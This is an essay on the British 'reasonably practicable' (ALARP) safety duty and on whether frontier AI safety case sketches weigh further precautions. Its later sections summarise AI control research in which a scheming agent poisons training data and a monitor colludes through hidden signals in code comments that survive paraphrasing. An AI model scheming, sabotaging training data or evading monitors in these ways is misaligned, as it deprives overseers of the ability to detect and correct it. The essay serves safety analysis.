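# Reasonably practicable risk reduction (ALARP) and its absence from frontier AI safety arguments

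## What "reasonably practicable" requires

In the United Kingdom, an employer whose work puts people at risk must reduce that risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers and engineers shorten the phrase to SFAIRP, and they call a risk that meets the standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule applies to coal mines, chemical works, railways, nuclear power stations and ordinary offices. Even when a risk is already below some limit, the employer must take every further precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety they add.

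Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have begun to borrow the safety case from these industries. In a safety case, an organisation sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be acceptably safe when people use it for a particular purpose in a particular place. A nuclear operator writes one to show that it understands its hazards and controls them. Much of the published work in AI consists of safety case sketches, which are outlines or templates meant to explore the form of the argument, not to justify a real release. Most argue only that a model's risk is below a threshold. A British safety inspector would also ask what else the developer could have done to reduce the risk.

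That question is for the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. For a chemical works, this is the operating company. For a frontier model, it would usually be the developer, though whether the British statute applies to AI developers is a separate legal question.

### From a mine roadway to a criminal statute

The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a British lawsuit over a death in a mine. A section of roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. According to the case summary in the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

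*Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. A mine owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. This was the Board's only defence, so the Court of Appeal had to decide in 1949 what "reasonably practicable" meant.

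Lord Justice Asquith's test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* still governs what is reasonably practicable. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the owner can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", they have discharged the burden. Otherwise they should have taken the precaution, and in *Edwards* the court found for the widow.

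A quarter of a century later, the UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* extended the phrase to almost all work. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 requires employers to protect, to the same standard, other people whom the business may affect, such as neighbours, passengers and members of the public. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal read "risk" in section 3 to mean the possibility of danger, so an employer can be prosecuted before anyone is harmed.

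In *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, the safety lawyers Elliott and Appleby stress that these duties carry criminal penalties. *Edwards* was a widow's civil claim for damages under an older statute, whereas the general duties of the 1974 Act create no rights in civil proceedings. The older cases still shape how people understand the phrase, as the casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable* points out, so the judge's formula in *Edwards* now helps to decide whether a company has committed a crime.

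The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also kept the burden of proof on the defendant. Under section 40, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than the accused did. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial, and an MP soon objected. In a written answer in Hansard (*HC Deb 18 February 1975*), the minister Harold Walker refused to amend the section, arguing that defendants will already have considered what means are practicable because their statutory duty requires it.

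Walker's reason depends on the duty holder having looked for further measures before anything went wrong, so that it can say why it rejected them. A company that never looked is badly placed at trial, because section 40 puts the burden of proof on the company, not the prosecutor. If a plausible precaution comes up, the company must show that the cost would have been disproportionate.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reminds its inspectors that only some legal duties carry the "reasonably practicable" qualification, and that for those that do, a court may ultimately decide whether the duty holder complied.

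### How inspectors apply it

Regulators make the judgement day to day, above all the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its short guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, treats ALARP and SFAIRP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, where the drafter must use the statutory words. The government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* likewise describes ALARP as the nuclear industry's everyday term for the duty in the Act. Some engineers, particularly in Australia, regard the two as different tests.

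Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's inspectors instead presume that the duty holder will adopt the measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. HSE gives two deliberately easy examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

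Few decisions need any arithmetic. Inspectors usually compare what the duty holder has done with relevant good practice, which means the controls that HSE recognises as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. A duty holder who wants to do something different must show that it works at least as well. The harder cases are complex or new, and HSE gives new technology as an example. In these cases, the duty holder follows any good practice that applies, then considers whether it could do more by comparing risk with sacrifice from first principles.

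The same guide warns inspectors against asking for too much. ALARP does not mean zero risk, so a risk that a duty holder has properly reduced may still harm people. Duty holders also do not have to install every control that someone can think of. If a few firms adopt a stricter standard, other firms do not have to follow it until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

### Three regions of risk

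The "reasonably practicable" test sets no numerical limit on risk. HSE does have numerical limits, but they belong to a framework that it devised for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to all workplace hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework sorts risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society" | The activity stops unless the duty holder can bring the risk down, or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
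| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Society puts up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the duty holder assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more unless reasonably practicable measures are available, but the legal duty continues |

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills fifty or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a study of the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a stadium crush.

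HSE offers all these figures as guidelines to be read with common sense, and it has kept them. In June 2025 it announced that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. A 2026 government reform of nuclear regulation also left the framework and its indicative numbers unchanged.

Keeping a risk under the upper limit is not enough to meet the duty, because sections 2, 3 and 40 contain no limit. The duty comes from the statute, which contains only the words "reasonably practicable", while the numbers are a regulator's policy on when to rule an activity out. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, points out that even under the framework, a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is also ALARP.

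The accident figures also suggest that staying under the limit does not discharge the duty. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and forestry, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. These were among the most dangerous jobs in Britain, yet their death rates were all less than a tenth of the limit for workers. If staying under the limit were enough, the average building firm could have stopped spending on safety. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control.

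The duty applies even to risks at the bottom of the table. Over the five years to 1998/99, the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1,510,000 annual risk of dying from a gas fire, a gas explosion or carbon monoxide, which is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE did not treat this low average as a defence, and it pursued negligent landlords because some of them were skipping simple and cheap checks on gas heaters. The example is imperfect, because the population average understates the risk to tenants of bad landlords, and HSE explained its action by public concern as well as by cost.

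### Two claims

Someone who argues that a system is safe enough may therefore be making either of two claims, or both. Let R be the residual risk, the risk that remains once the duty holder's chosen measures are in place, and let T be a stated threshold. The threshold claim is:

R ≤ T

The further-measures claim is that the duty holder has left out nothing reasonably practicable:

for every feasible measure m not adopted, cost(m) > d × benefit(m)

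Here cost(m) is the whole sacrifice m requires, in money, time and trouble, and benefit(m) is the value of the risk reduction m would add to that from measures already in place. The duty holder multiplies the benefit by the disproportion factor, d, before comparing it with the cost. If d is 1, the test is an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and a higher d gives more weight to safety.

The further-measures claim does not depend on T, and it depends on R only through the amount by which a measure would reduce R. To refute a threshold claim, a critic has to show that the total risk is higher than the duty holder estimated, whereas refuting a further-measures claim requires identifying one reasonably practicable measure that the duty holder did not take.

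The threshold claim can be true while the further-measures claim is false. In an invented factory, forty people work around an open solvent tank, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in a vapour fire. That is twenty times below HSE's limit for workers, so with T at 1 in 1,000 the threshold claim is true. An extractor fan would halve the risk and cost £400 a year. Across forty workers it would prevent, on average, 0.001 deaths a year, worth £1,000 at HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million per death prevented. The fan would be worth buying even with d at 1, so the further-measures claim is false until the owner fits it.

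Now suppose the owner switches to a more dangerous process, in which each worker has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed each year. The owner has already installed every cheap control. The only further measure that would help is a remotely operated line, which would remove the risk entirely but cost £2 million a year. Forty workers at 1 in 500 comes to 0.08 deaths a year, valued at £80,000, so the line costs twenty-five times its benefit and the owner could refuse it even with d at 10. The owner could also refuse to shut the process down if that meant giving up £2 million a year. The further-measures claim is therefore true even though the risk is twice the limit.

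The framework sets an upper limit on risk because, on cost and benefit alone, a profitable enough process could justify exposing its workers to almost anything. HSE describes the test above that limit as one of equity, and the test below it as mainly one of utility. Above the limit, the benefits to everyone else no longer count as a reason to impose the risk.

Hazards that no available control can adequately reduce are rare, but the dye chemical 2-naphthylamine comes close to being one. It is a potent carcinogen that readily turns from solid to vapour, and regulators banned its manufacture and use in 1967 because they could find no control they trusted. The Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, later kept the ban on the slightly different ground that industry had good alternatives, so controlling the substance would take disproportionate effort. On that reasoning, giving up the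 chemical was itself a reasonably practicable measure.

Regulators sometimes write both claims into one rule. Under the regulations on hazardous substances in force in 2001, some chemicals had a maximum exposure limit. An employer had to keep exposure under the limit and then reduce it as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable, so an air measurement under the maximum was not enough to show compliance.

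The further-measures claim can also stop being true. If a supplier brings out a cheap new control, a risk that has not changed may no longer be ALARP, so HSE tells duty holders to review the available controls from time to time. But HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may cost grossly more than the improvement is worth, though a partial upgrade may not.

### A test under revision

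Not every lawyer accepts that the disproportion must be "gross". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The law firm Burges Salmon highlights this passage in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. Mance thought an employer only had to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found the case law inconsistent and reported disagreement over whether Mance's remark binds other courts. It also noted that other countries do not use the concept.

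The Taskforce wanted legislation to replace gross disproportion with proportionality, judged by factors such as the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost, and whether a measure might stop a desirable activity altogether. It objected to expensive precautions that achieve next to nothing. In one of its examples, the designers of a reactor added costly air filters during the British approval process, and the resulting cut in emissions amounted to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The example is fair, but it illustrates the timidity of duty holders more than a fault in the test, because *Edwards* allows an employer to refuse a filter that adds so little safety at high cost. By the Taskforce's own account, companies often add controls because they expect that to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator.

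The UK government answered in March 2026 that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation to help employers in the nuclear industry, and that it intended to do so by the end of the year. A definition might be useful, because the government's own summary of the case law reverses the comparison. It describes a measure as required so long as its *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to its cost, when the test is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

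In the notation above, this is an argument about d. If the Taskforce had got everything it asked for, d would have fallen towards 1, but a duty holder would still have had to consider each measure and justify leaving it out. The government also asked an expert panel to consider a bigger change, which is whether ONR should deem nuclear risks at or below the broadly acceptable level to be ALARP unless there are compelling reasons to the contrary. A nuclear site with very low risks could then normally show that they are ALARP by showing that they are at or below that level. The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, the trade journalist Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had assessed some of the promised clarifications, including those on risk definitions, as more than 90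 days late.

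## How to check whether a published AI safety argument addresses further measures

People who write safety arguments for AI systems rarely announce which of the two claims they are making. They usually conclude that a system poses no "unacceptable risk", and those words could stand for either. One engineer who calls a risk acceptable means that it is under a limit. Another means that it is under the limit and that nothing practicable remains to be done about it. Four questions usually show which of the two a reader is dealing with:

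1. What is the top claim, the statement that the rest of the argument exists to support?
2. Do the authors list any measures that they considered and rejected?
3. Do they state a cost or a benefit for any rejected measure?
4. Do they explain why they reduced the risk no further once it met the threshold?

A reader can test the top claim by imagining that the developer skipped one cheap precaution. If the claim would still be true, it is a threshold claim, however it is worded.

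An argument whose top-level claim is a risk threshold may still address further measures lower down. The obvious place to look is an options register, a written list of the measures considered, with the reason for adopting or rejecting each. A list of adopted safeguards is not an options register, nor is a list of ideas that developers might try one day. The costs can be described without figures. For example, a developer might write that it had not demanded identity documents because this would shut out millions of legitimate users to stop very few criminals, which states both a cost and a benefit.

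If a safety argument has no register of further measures, the reader can ask why the developer stopped adding measures. "We could think of nothing else" would answer that question, though an inspector would test the claim. It would not be enough to say that the risk met the threshold, because that only repeats the threshold claim.

A "no" to any of these questions is a claim about the whole document, including its footnotes, and a word search is a poor substitute for reading it. One of the papers below contains the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", but the idea is not applied in its worked example. Another comes closest to the idea in a footnote that contains neither "practicable" nor "cost".

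### Seven sketches and their top claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that the probability of AI systems causing a catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. It sorts the possible arguments into four families, and several later sketches use the same terms. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause the catastrophe even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the catastrophe, and in a trustworthiness argument, that the system would behave well even if it could do harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the word of a credible AI adviser.

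The paper illustrates the families with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk, a prisoner, or someone who would never steal. Alternatively, the owner may trust a security manager who says the diamond is safe. Each is a reason to think the theft unlikely, but none requires the owner to ask what a better lock would cost.

In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues gave a much stricter figure as an example in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They defined unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Their example system stays below that level because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities.

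In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose not to use a numerical threshold because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. Their top claim is that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, supported by an inability argument. One branch of the argument concerns an amateur with some technical skill and a budget of up to $1,000 who wants to break into critical infrastructure. The developer tests the model on puzzles that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. The branch holds if the model cannot raise the amateur to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession.

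*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is about the danger that an AI system will scheme, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. In the paper's example, a company uses an AI agent to prepare training data for other models, and the agent might poison the data. The top claim is that deploying the agent poses no unacceptable risk within its one-year lifetime.

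By 2025 some authors had begun to assume models for which inability arguments no longer work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes an assistant that could give a malicious amateur real help. Its top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not cause expected large-scale harm above a threshold T. The paper leaves the unit open but suggests deaths or financial damage per year.

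A threshold can also be an error rate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI researcher working inside the company that built it. The developer trains the system by having two copies debate each other's answers, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. One copy advises staff but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and the developer then resets the data centre. The argument has four steps:

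1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. At that level of play, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a bound, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Here ε serves the same purpose as T does elsewhere. The paper also lists six ideas for checking that a model has not avoided good strategies during training to escape being trained towards them. It gives no cost for any of them, and they are research proposals for making the main argument work, not extra precautions for a finished system.

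Anthropic's three sketches from 2024, which Roger Grosse wrote up on the company's alignment blog, were less complete. They concern ASL-4, a tier in the company's AI Safety Levels, under which more capable models need stricter safeguards. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model computes internally), one on AI control, and one on an analysis of the incentives that training creates. A forum post about them, *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, quotes Grosse's warning that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Since no threshold was met, there is no stopping point for the developer to justify, but a reader has, if anything, more reason to ask what else it could do.

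The table gives the answers for the main text of five of these papers, leaving appendices aside.

| Paper | Top claim | Measures considered and rejected | Cost or benefit of a rejected measure | Reason for stopping at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | Probability of catastrophe below an acceptable level, such as 0.1% | No list | Only a remark that people cannot practically check masses of technical output | None |
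| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | Probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year | No list | None for a safeguard; the authors cost the safety-case process itself | None in the example, though the text describes a region where developers must implement all reasonable mitigations |
| Goemans and colleagues, November 2024 | No unacceptable cyber risk | No list | None; the authors leave the benefits of AI out of the analysis | None |
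| Balesni and colleagues, November 2024 | No unacceptable risk in a one-year deployment | Two monitoring designs, which the developer replaces after they fail tests | Only a remark that human review of every action could be too costly | A judge finds a 0.75% risk acceptable |
| Clymer and colleagues, May 2025 | Expected harm not above T | No list, but a price limit on one safeguard | No cost set against a benefit | None in the argument; a footnote expects developers to go further |

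Threshold reasoning continues in newer papers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, including one for "threshold-based risk acceptance" and another for marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already cause or permit.

### The region that the example leaves out

Buhl and colleagues came closest to British practice in 2024. In section 4.2 of their paper, on the objectives a safety case must meet, they report that other industries commonly set several risk thresholds that divide risk into regions. Developers must not enter the region of "unacceptable risk", and they need no further mitigations in the region of "acceptable" risk. In the region between them, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which they describe as a region "where all reasonable mitigations must be implemented".

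This is nearly HSE's framework, but its explanation omits gross disproportion and its bottom region is more lenient. A developer who followed the passage would still have to make both claims for any risk in the middle region.

The worked example has no middle region. Section 4.2 uses 10⁻⁷ to illustrate a typical objective, and the paper's table of components lists it as the sample case's only objective. The same table describes a system that anyone with a free online account can use, where an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. An inspector would want to know why the developer did not check users' identities or review more of their activity. The developer can complete the sample argument without answering, by showing that the probability is below 10⁻⁷.

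Leaving the middle region out can fairly be defended, because at a threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year the threshold claim very nearly implies the further-measures claim. That threshold is 2,000 times stricter than HSE's Canvey Island limit for accidents that kill fifty or more. If the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, the remaining risk is 0.0001 expected deaths a year, worth about £100 at HSE's £1 million per death. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse any measure that cost more than £1,000 a year.

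The defence depends on two things that the example does not supply. The objective covers every event with *at least* 1,000 deaths, and if the event could kill ten million people, the same probability comes to one expected death a year. Preventing that death would be worth £1 million a year before any disproportion factor, which would pay for substantial identity checking.

The developer would also have to show that the probability is as low as 10⁻⁷. Buhl and colleagues did not expect this soon, and thought early safety cases might instead use broad, qualitative objectives or proxies such as a limit on the model's capabilities. A developer who shows only that its model failed a set of hacking tests has not established that probability, so it cannot use the calculation to conclude that further measures would be worthless.

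An inability argument could also justify rejecting all further safeguards if the model could do no harm with every safeguard removed, since adding them would bring no benefit. The cyber template requires less than this, because it allows a model to help an amateur as long as the amateur stays below the level of an apprentice. That help is a residual risk, and training the model to refuse hacking requests might reduce it with little effort.

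Goemans and colleagues identify weak points in their argument, which they call defeaters. For example, new kinds of attack might do harm before monitoring could catch them, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. They write that a comprehensive safety case should state the mitigations for each defeater. Those mitigations would support the threshold claim, but the template does not require developers to say which possible mitigations they left out. Goemans and colleagues also assume that whoever set the acceptable level of risk has already taken benefits into account. That may be a reasonable way to set T, but it does not help a developer decide on a single safeguard, which requires knowing how much that safeguard would reduce the model's usefulness.

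### Rejected measures and their costs

The scheming sketch contains the fullest record of measures that a developer tried and abandoned. In its imagined deployment, researchers tell the agent to replace some cryptocurrency addresses in a training set with the address of a wallet that the agent controls, and it succeeds about half the time. One team then designs defences, another tries to defeat them, and a judge decides when the defences are good enough.

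The defenders begin with a "trusted monitor", a weaker model that they consider too limited to scheme. It scores the agent's outputs, and people review the most suspicious 0.5%. This monitor misses subtle attacks, so the defenders replace it with a copy of the agent's own model. The copy is better at spotting attacks but might collude with the agent, so the defenders paraphrase the agent's outputs to destroy any secret signals. The attackers find signals in code comments that survive the paraphrasing. In the last round, the defenders keep the second monitor and add probes, simple classifiers that read the agent's internal activity.

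The final design misses 1% of attacks automatically, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that reach them:

1% + (99% × 0.5%) = 1.495%

About half of the missed attacks fail because of the agent's own mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75%. The judge accepts this, and the process ends.

The developer gives up each design because it failed a test, never because of its cost, and doesn't return to the trusted monitor. That model was too weak to do the job alone, but it was cheap, already built and unlikely to collude. Adding it to the final design might catch attacks that the colluding monitor lets through, and the authors recommend several layers of defence elsewhere in the paper. A developer making the further-measures claim would have to explain why it dropped this layer.

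The sketch's figures can be used to estimate the benefit of another measure, having a second person review every flagged output. If the second reviewer missed attacks at the same rate as the first, and independently, the share of attacks that get through would fall to about 1.0025%. This would cut the final risk by a third, from 0.75% to about 0.5%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller and might not justify the extra reviewing. But a judge who asks only whether 0.75% is acceptable has no reason to check whether it does.

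In their background section, Balesni and colleagues say that having trusted people check everything an AI system does could be "incredibly costly" and therefore impractical. This is a brief further-measures argument, since it names a measure and gives a reason for rejecting it. It rules out reviewing everything, but it doesn't settle whether a company that reviews the most suspicious 0.5% of outputs should review 1% or 5%. In their worked example, they set aside false alarms and any loss in the agent's usefulness, explaining that a safety case is not concerned with how much useful work the developer gets. That is correct for a threshold claim, but a developer making a further-measures claim would need both figures, because they account for a large part of the burden of stricter monitoring.

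The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues rates its arguments as weak, moderate or strong for "practicality", which indicates how soon a developer could use them. A strong rating means that the argument needs no fundamental research, and at most some implementation work that a frontier company could finish within a year. Despite the similar name, these ratings do not assess practicability, because they do not compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. Someone compiling an options register could still use them to separate the options that exist from those that are still research.

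The same paper shows how a developer can treat an available measure as a response to trouble and not as a precaution. Suppose a company withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempting a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches any is:

P(success) ÷ [P(caught) + P(success)]

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 38% chance of capture, both invented figures, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. According to the paper, a real company might respond to a failed attempt less drastically, such as by using more computing power for monitoring. If this changed the chances to 1% and 39%, the chance of catastrophe would halve. A British inspector would ask why the company was waiting for an attempt before adding the monitoring.

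### A footnote and an unused calculation

The 2025 misuse case has the best tools for weighing further measures. Clymer and colleagues describe six adopted safeguards:

- training the assistant to refuse harmful requests
- checks on users' identities
- classifiers that screen requests and answers
- account bans, with reports to the police in the worst cases
- payments for reported jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round the safeguards
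- updates every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks

They chose this set because they expected frontier companies to use such safeguards and thought them somewhat effective. They note that other combinations are possible but do not say what those are or why a developer might prefer this one.

Only one safeguard on the list is limited by a judgement about its benefit. The developer buys jailbreaks on the black market only if the price is below what an amateur attacker might conceivably spend. This limit is sensible, since no amateur could afford more expensive jailbreaks and buying them would not reduce the risk from amateurs.

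To find out how well the safeguards work, the developer pays a team to break them and records how long this takes. It then estimates how the lost time would affect real attackers. For a given version of the assistant, the expected yearly harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower *p(t)* because attackers spend part of their time getting round them. The authors subtract the harm that would occur without the assistant and compare the difference with T.

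A developer could use the same model to value a measure it has not adopted, by calculating R with and without it. The harm that would occur anyway appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the benefit is the fall in R. Suppose, with invented figures, that T is £10 million a year and that the assistant adds £6 million of expected harm. Updating the safeguards every hour instead of every day would reduce this to £4 million and cost £500,000. The developer meets the threshold either way, but under the British test it would still have to make the change, because the benefit is four times the cost even before any disproportion factor is applied.

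The paper comes close to this use of the model when it discusses "societal" measures, such as using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. According to the paper, the model could calculate how much such measures reduce the overall risk, but the measures are outside the scope of the case. The paper therefore lists extra mitigations without weighing anything against them.

The main argument allows a developer one month to respond to new jailbreaks. In a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, T, so a month is soon enough. The authors call this figure arbitrary, and the argument gives no reason to try for a week. In a footnote, however, they go further and expect developers in practice to respond as quickly as feasible, especially where reducing the risk is "tractable" or would make a large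 difference, even if the risk is already below the threshold.

Ease and effect are roughly the two factors weighed in *Edwards*. But the footnote is a prediction about how developers will behave, and a developer could ignore it and still complete the safety case. The argument is a tree of claims, each supported by smaller claims or by evidence, and no branch states that the developer has taken the tractable measures.

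Elsewhere, these papers consider cost carefully, but mostly the cost of producing evidence. Buhl and colleagues discuss the expense of risk management and documentation in their 2024 paper. Goemans and colleagues warn that experiments with human volunteers are expensive. In the misuse case, Clymer and colleagues worry that over-cautious evaluations would burden companies unnecessarily. None of the five main texts compares the cost of a safeguard the developer left out with the risk it would have removed.

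In an ordinary safety case, engineers would have many chances to record such comparisons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as continuing from the start of development to decommissioning, and safety engineers have criticised the AI sketches for departing from that practice.

### Company documents

A sketch of a safety argument can leave costs out because nobody has to pay them. Developers' own documents concern real models and real budgets, but their stated aims are still mostly about levels of risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It also wrote that the governance of these risks should be "proportional". A reader should check what is in proportion to what, since stricter rules for more capable models are proportional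 in one sense without requiring anyone to weigh a particular safeguard.

A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with recommendations for the whole industry aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". It matches capability levels with the heightened mitigations each would call for. Under a scheme like this, a developer owes more safety when its model reaches a higher capability level, whereas under the British duty a developer owes more whenever a worthwhile measure is available. Other companies use thresholds as triggers too. According to the debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents.

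A reader should trace a top claim to its definition. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety case should demonstrate that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". In HSE's vocabulary, this would also be a claim about further measures, because a risk in the tolerable region must be ALARP. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence. But it describes two forms of argument, inability and control, and a developer can complete either by showing that misuse is unlikely to succeed, without addressing further measures.

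In 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time and published its reasoning in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*. The report's top claim is that the safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's own policy. This resembles a British duty holder's appeal to relevant good practice, but in Britain HSE decides what counts as good practice. A company that meets its own standard has done what it promised, but whether it left out a reasonable measure depends on how it wrote the standard. A reader therefore has to ask the four questions about the policy as well as the report.

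In a companion report on activating the protections, Anthropic describes the measures it adopted, including classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information, limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The company expected its first version to be imperfect and planned to improve it. The security measures are meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against attackers other than states. A reader can clearly ask why the developer stopped there. Resisting a state's intelligence service might well cost grossly more than it was worth for that model, and saying so, with reasons, would be a small part of a further-measures argument.

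The published safeguards report is redacted. Anthropic says the internal version contains more detail on sensitive matters, including proprietary information and preliminary analyses. If a redacted report like this contains no options register, outsiders cannot conclude that the company never kept one.

Anthropic later tried to make a safety case about a model's own conduct, in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work it was given. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses that report. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages, with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman said that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model is too weak to need safeguards,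 and the model's safety depends on which safeguards the developer chose and which it rejected. Working on real deployments also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, and a developer would need to know them before it could say what a rejected measure would have required.

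## The safety engineers' objection and the reasons for the omission

Some engineers who study safety cases for aircraft, cars and hospitals think the method was borrowed badly for AI. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York set out this complaint at length in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026). Their survey lists thirteen papers and company policies, including most of the well-known safety case sketches.

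Safety engineers object mainly to the timing of the argument. An AI developer trains a model, tests it, and then writes an argument that the finished model is safe to release. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins. An airliner is safe because its engineers made many decisions during development that lowered the chance of an accident. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step. The AI sketches, by contrast, call a model safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it at release.

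Feakins and colleagues want a record of decisions that developers make early in a model's development. A developer might change the training data, or the later stages of training, to limit what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its managers might hesitate to adopt a new architecture that performs better but hides the model's reasoning. Each decision is a choice between options with different risks. A developer that recorded such choices and the reasons for them would have much of an options register by the time the model was ready.

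The safety engineers also dispute the usual argument for safety cases, that other industries have used them successfully. If AI developers adopt the name and the diagrams without the engineering methods, that success is not evidence that safety cases will work for AI. This is fair, though the evidence from other industries is also weaker than the argument implies. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that critics see a lack of robust evidence for safety cases as a form of regulation, and that in practice people adopt them because they look sensible. Habli also co-wrote the paper that raises the safety engineers' objection.

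### Two sentences on ALARP

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains ALARP in only two sentences. The principle appears in section 3.3.1, on risk assessment, as a way to deal with catastrophes so severe that no probability seems small enough. According to the paper, a duty holder who thinks that further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement might choose to deploy the system regardless.

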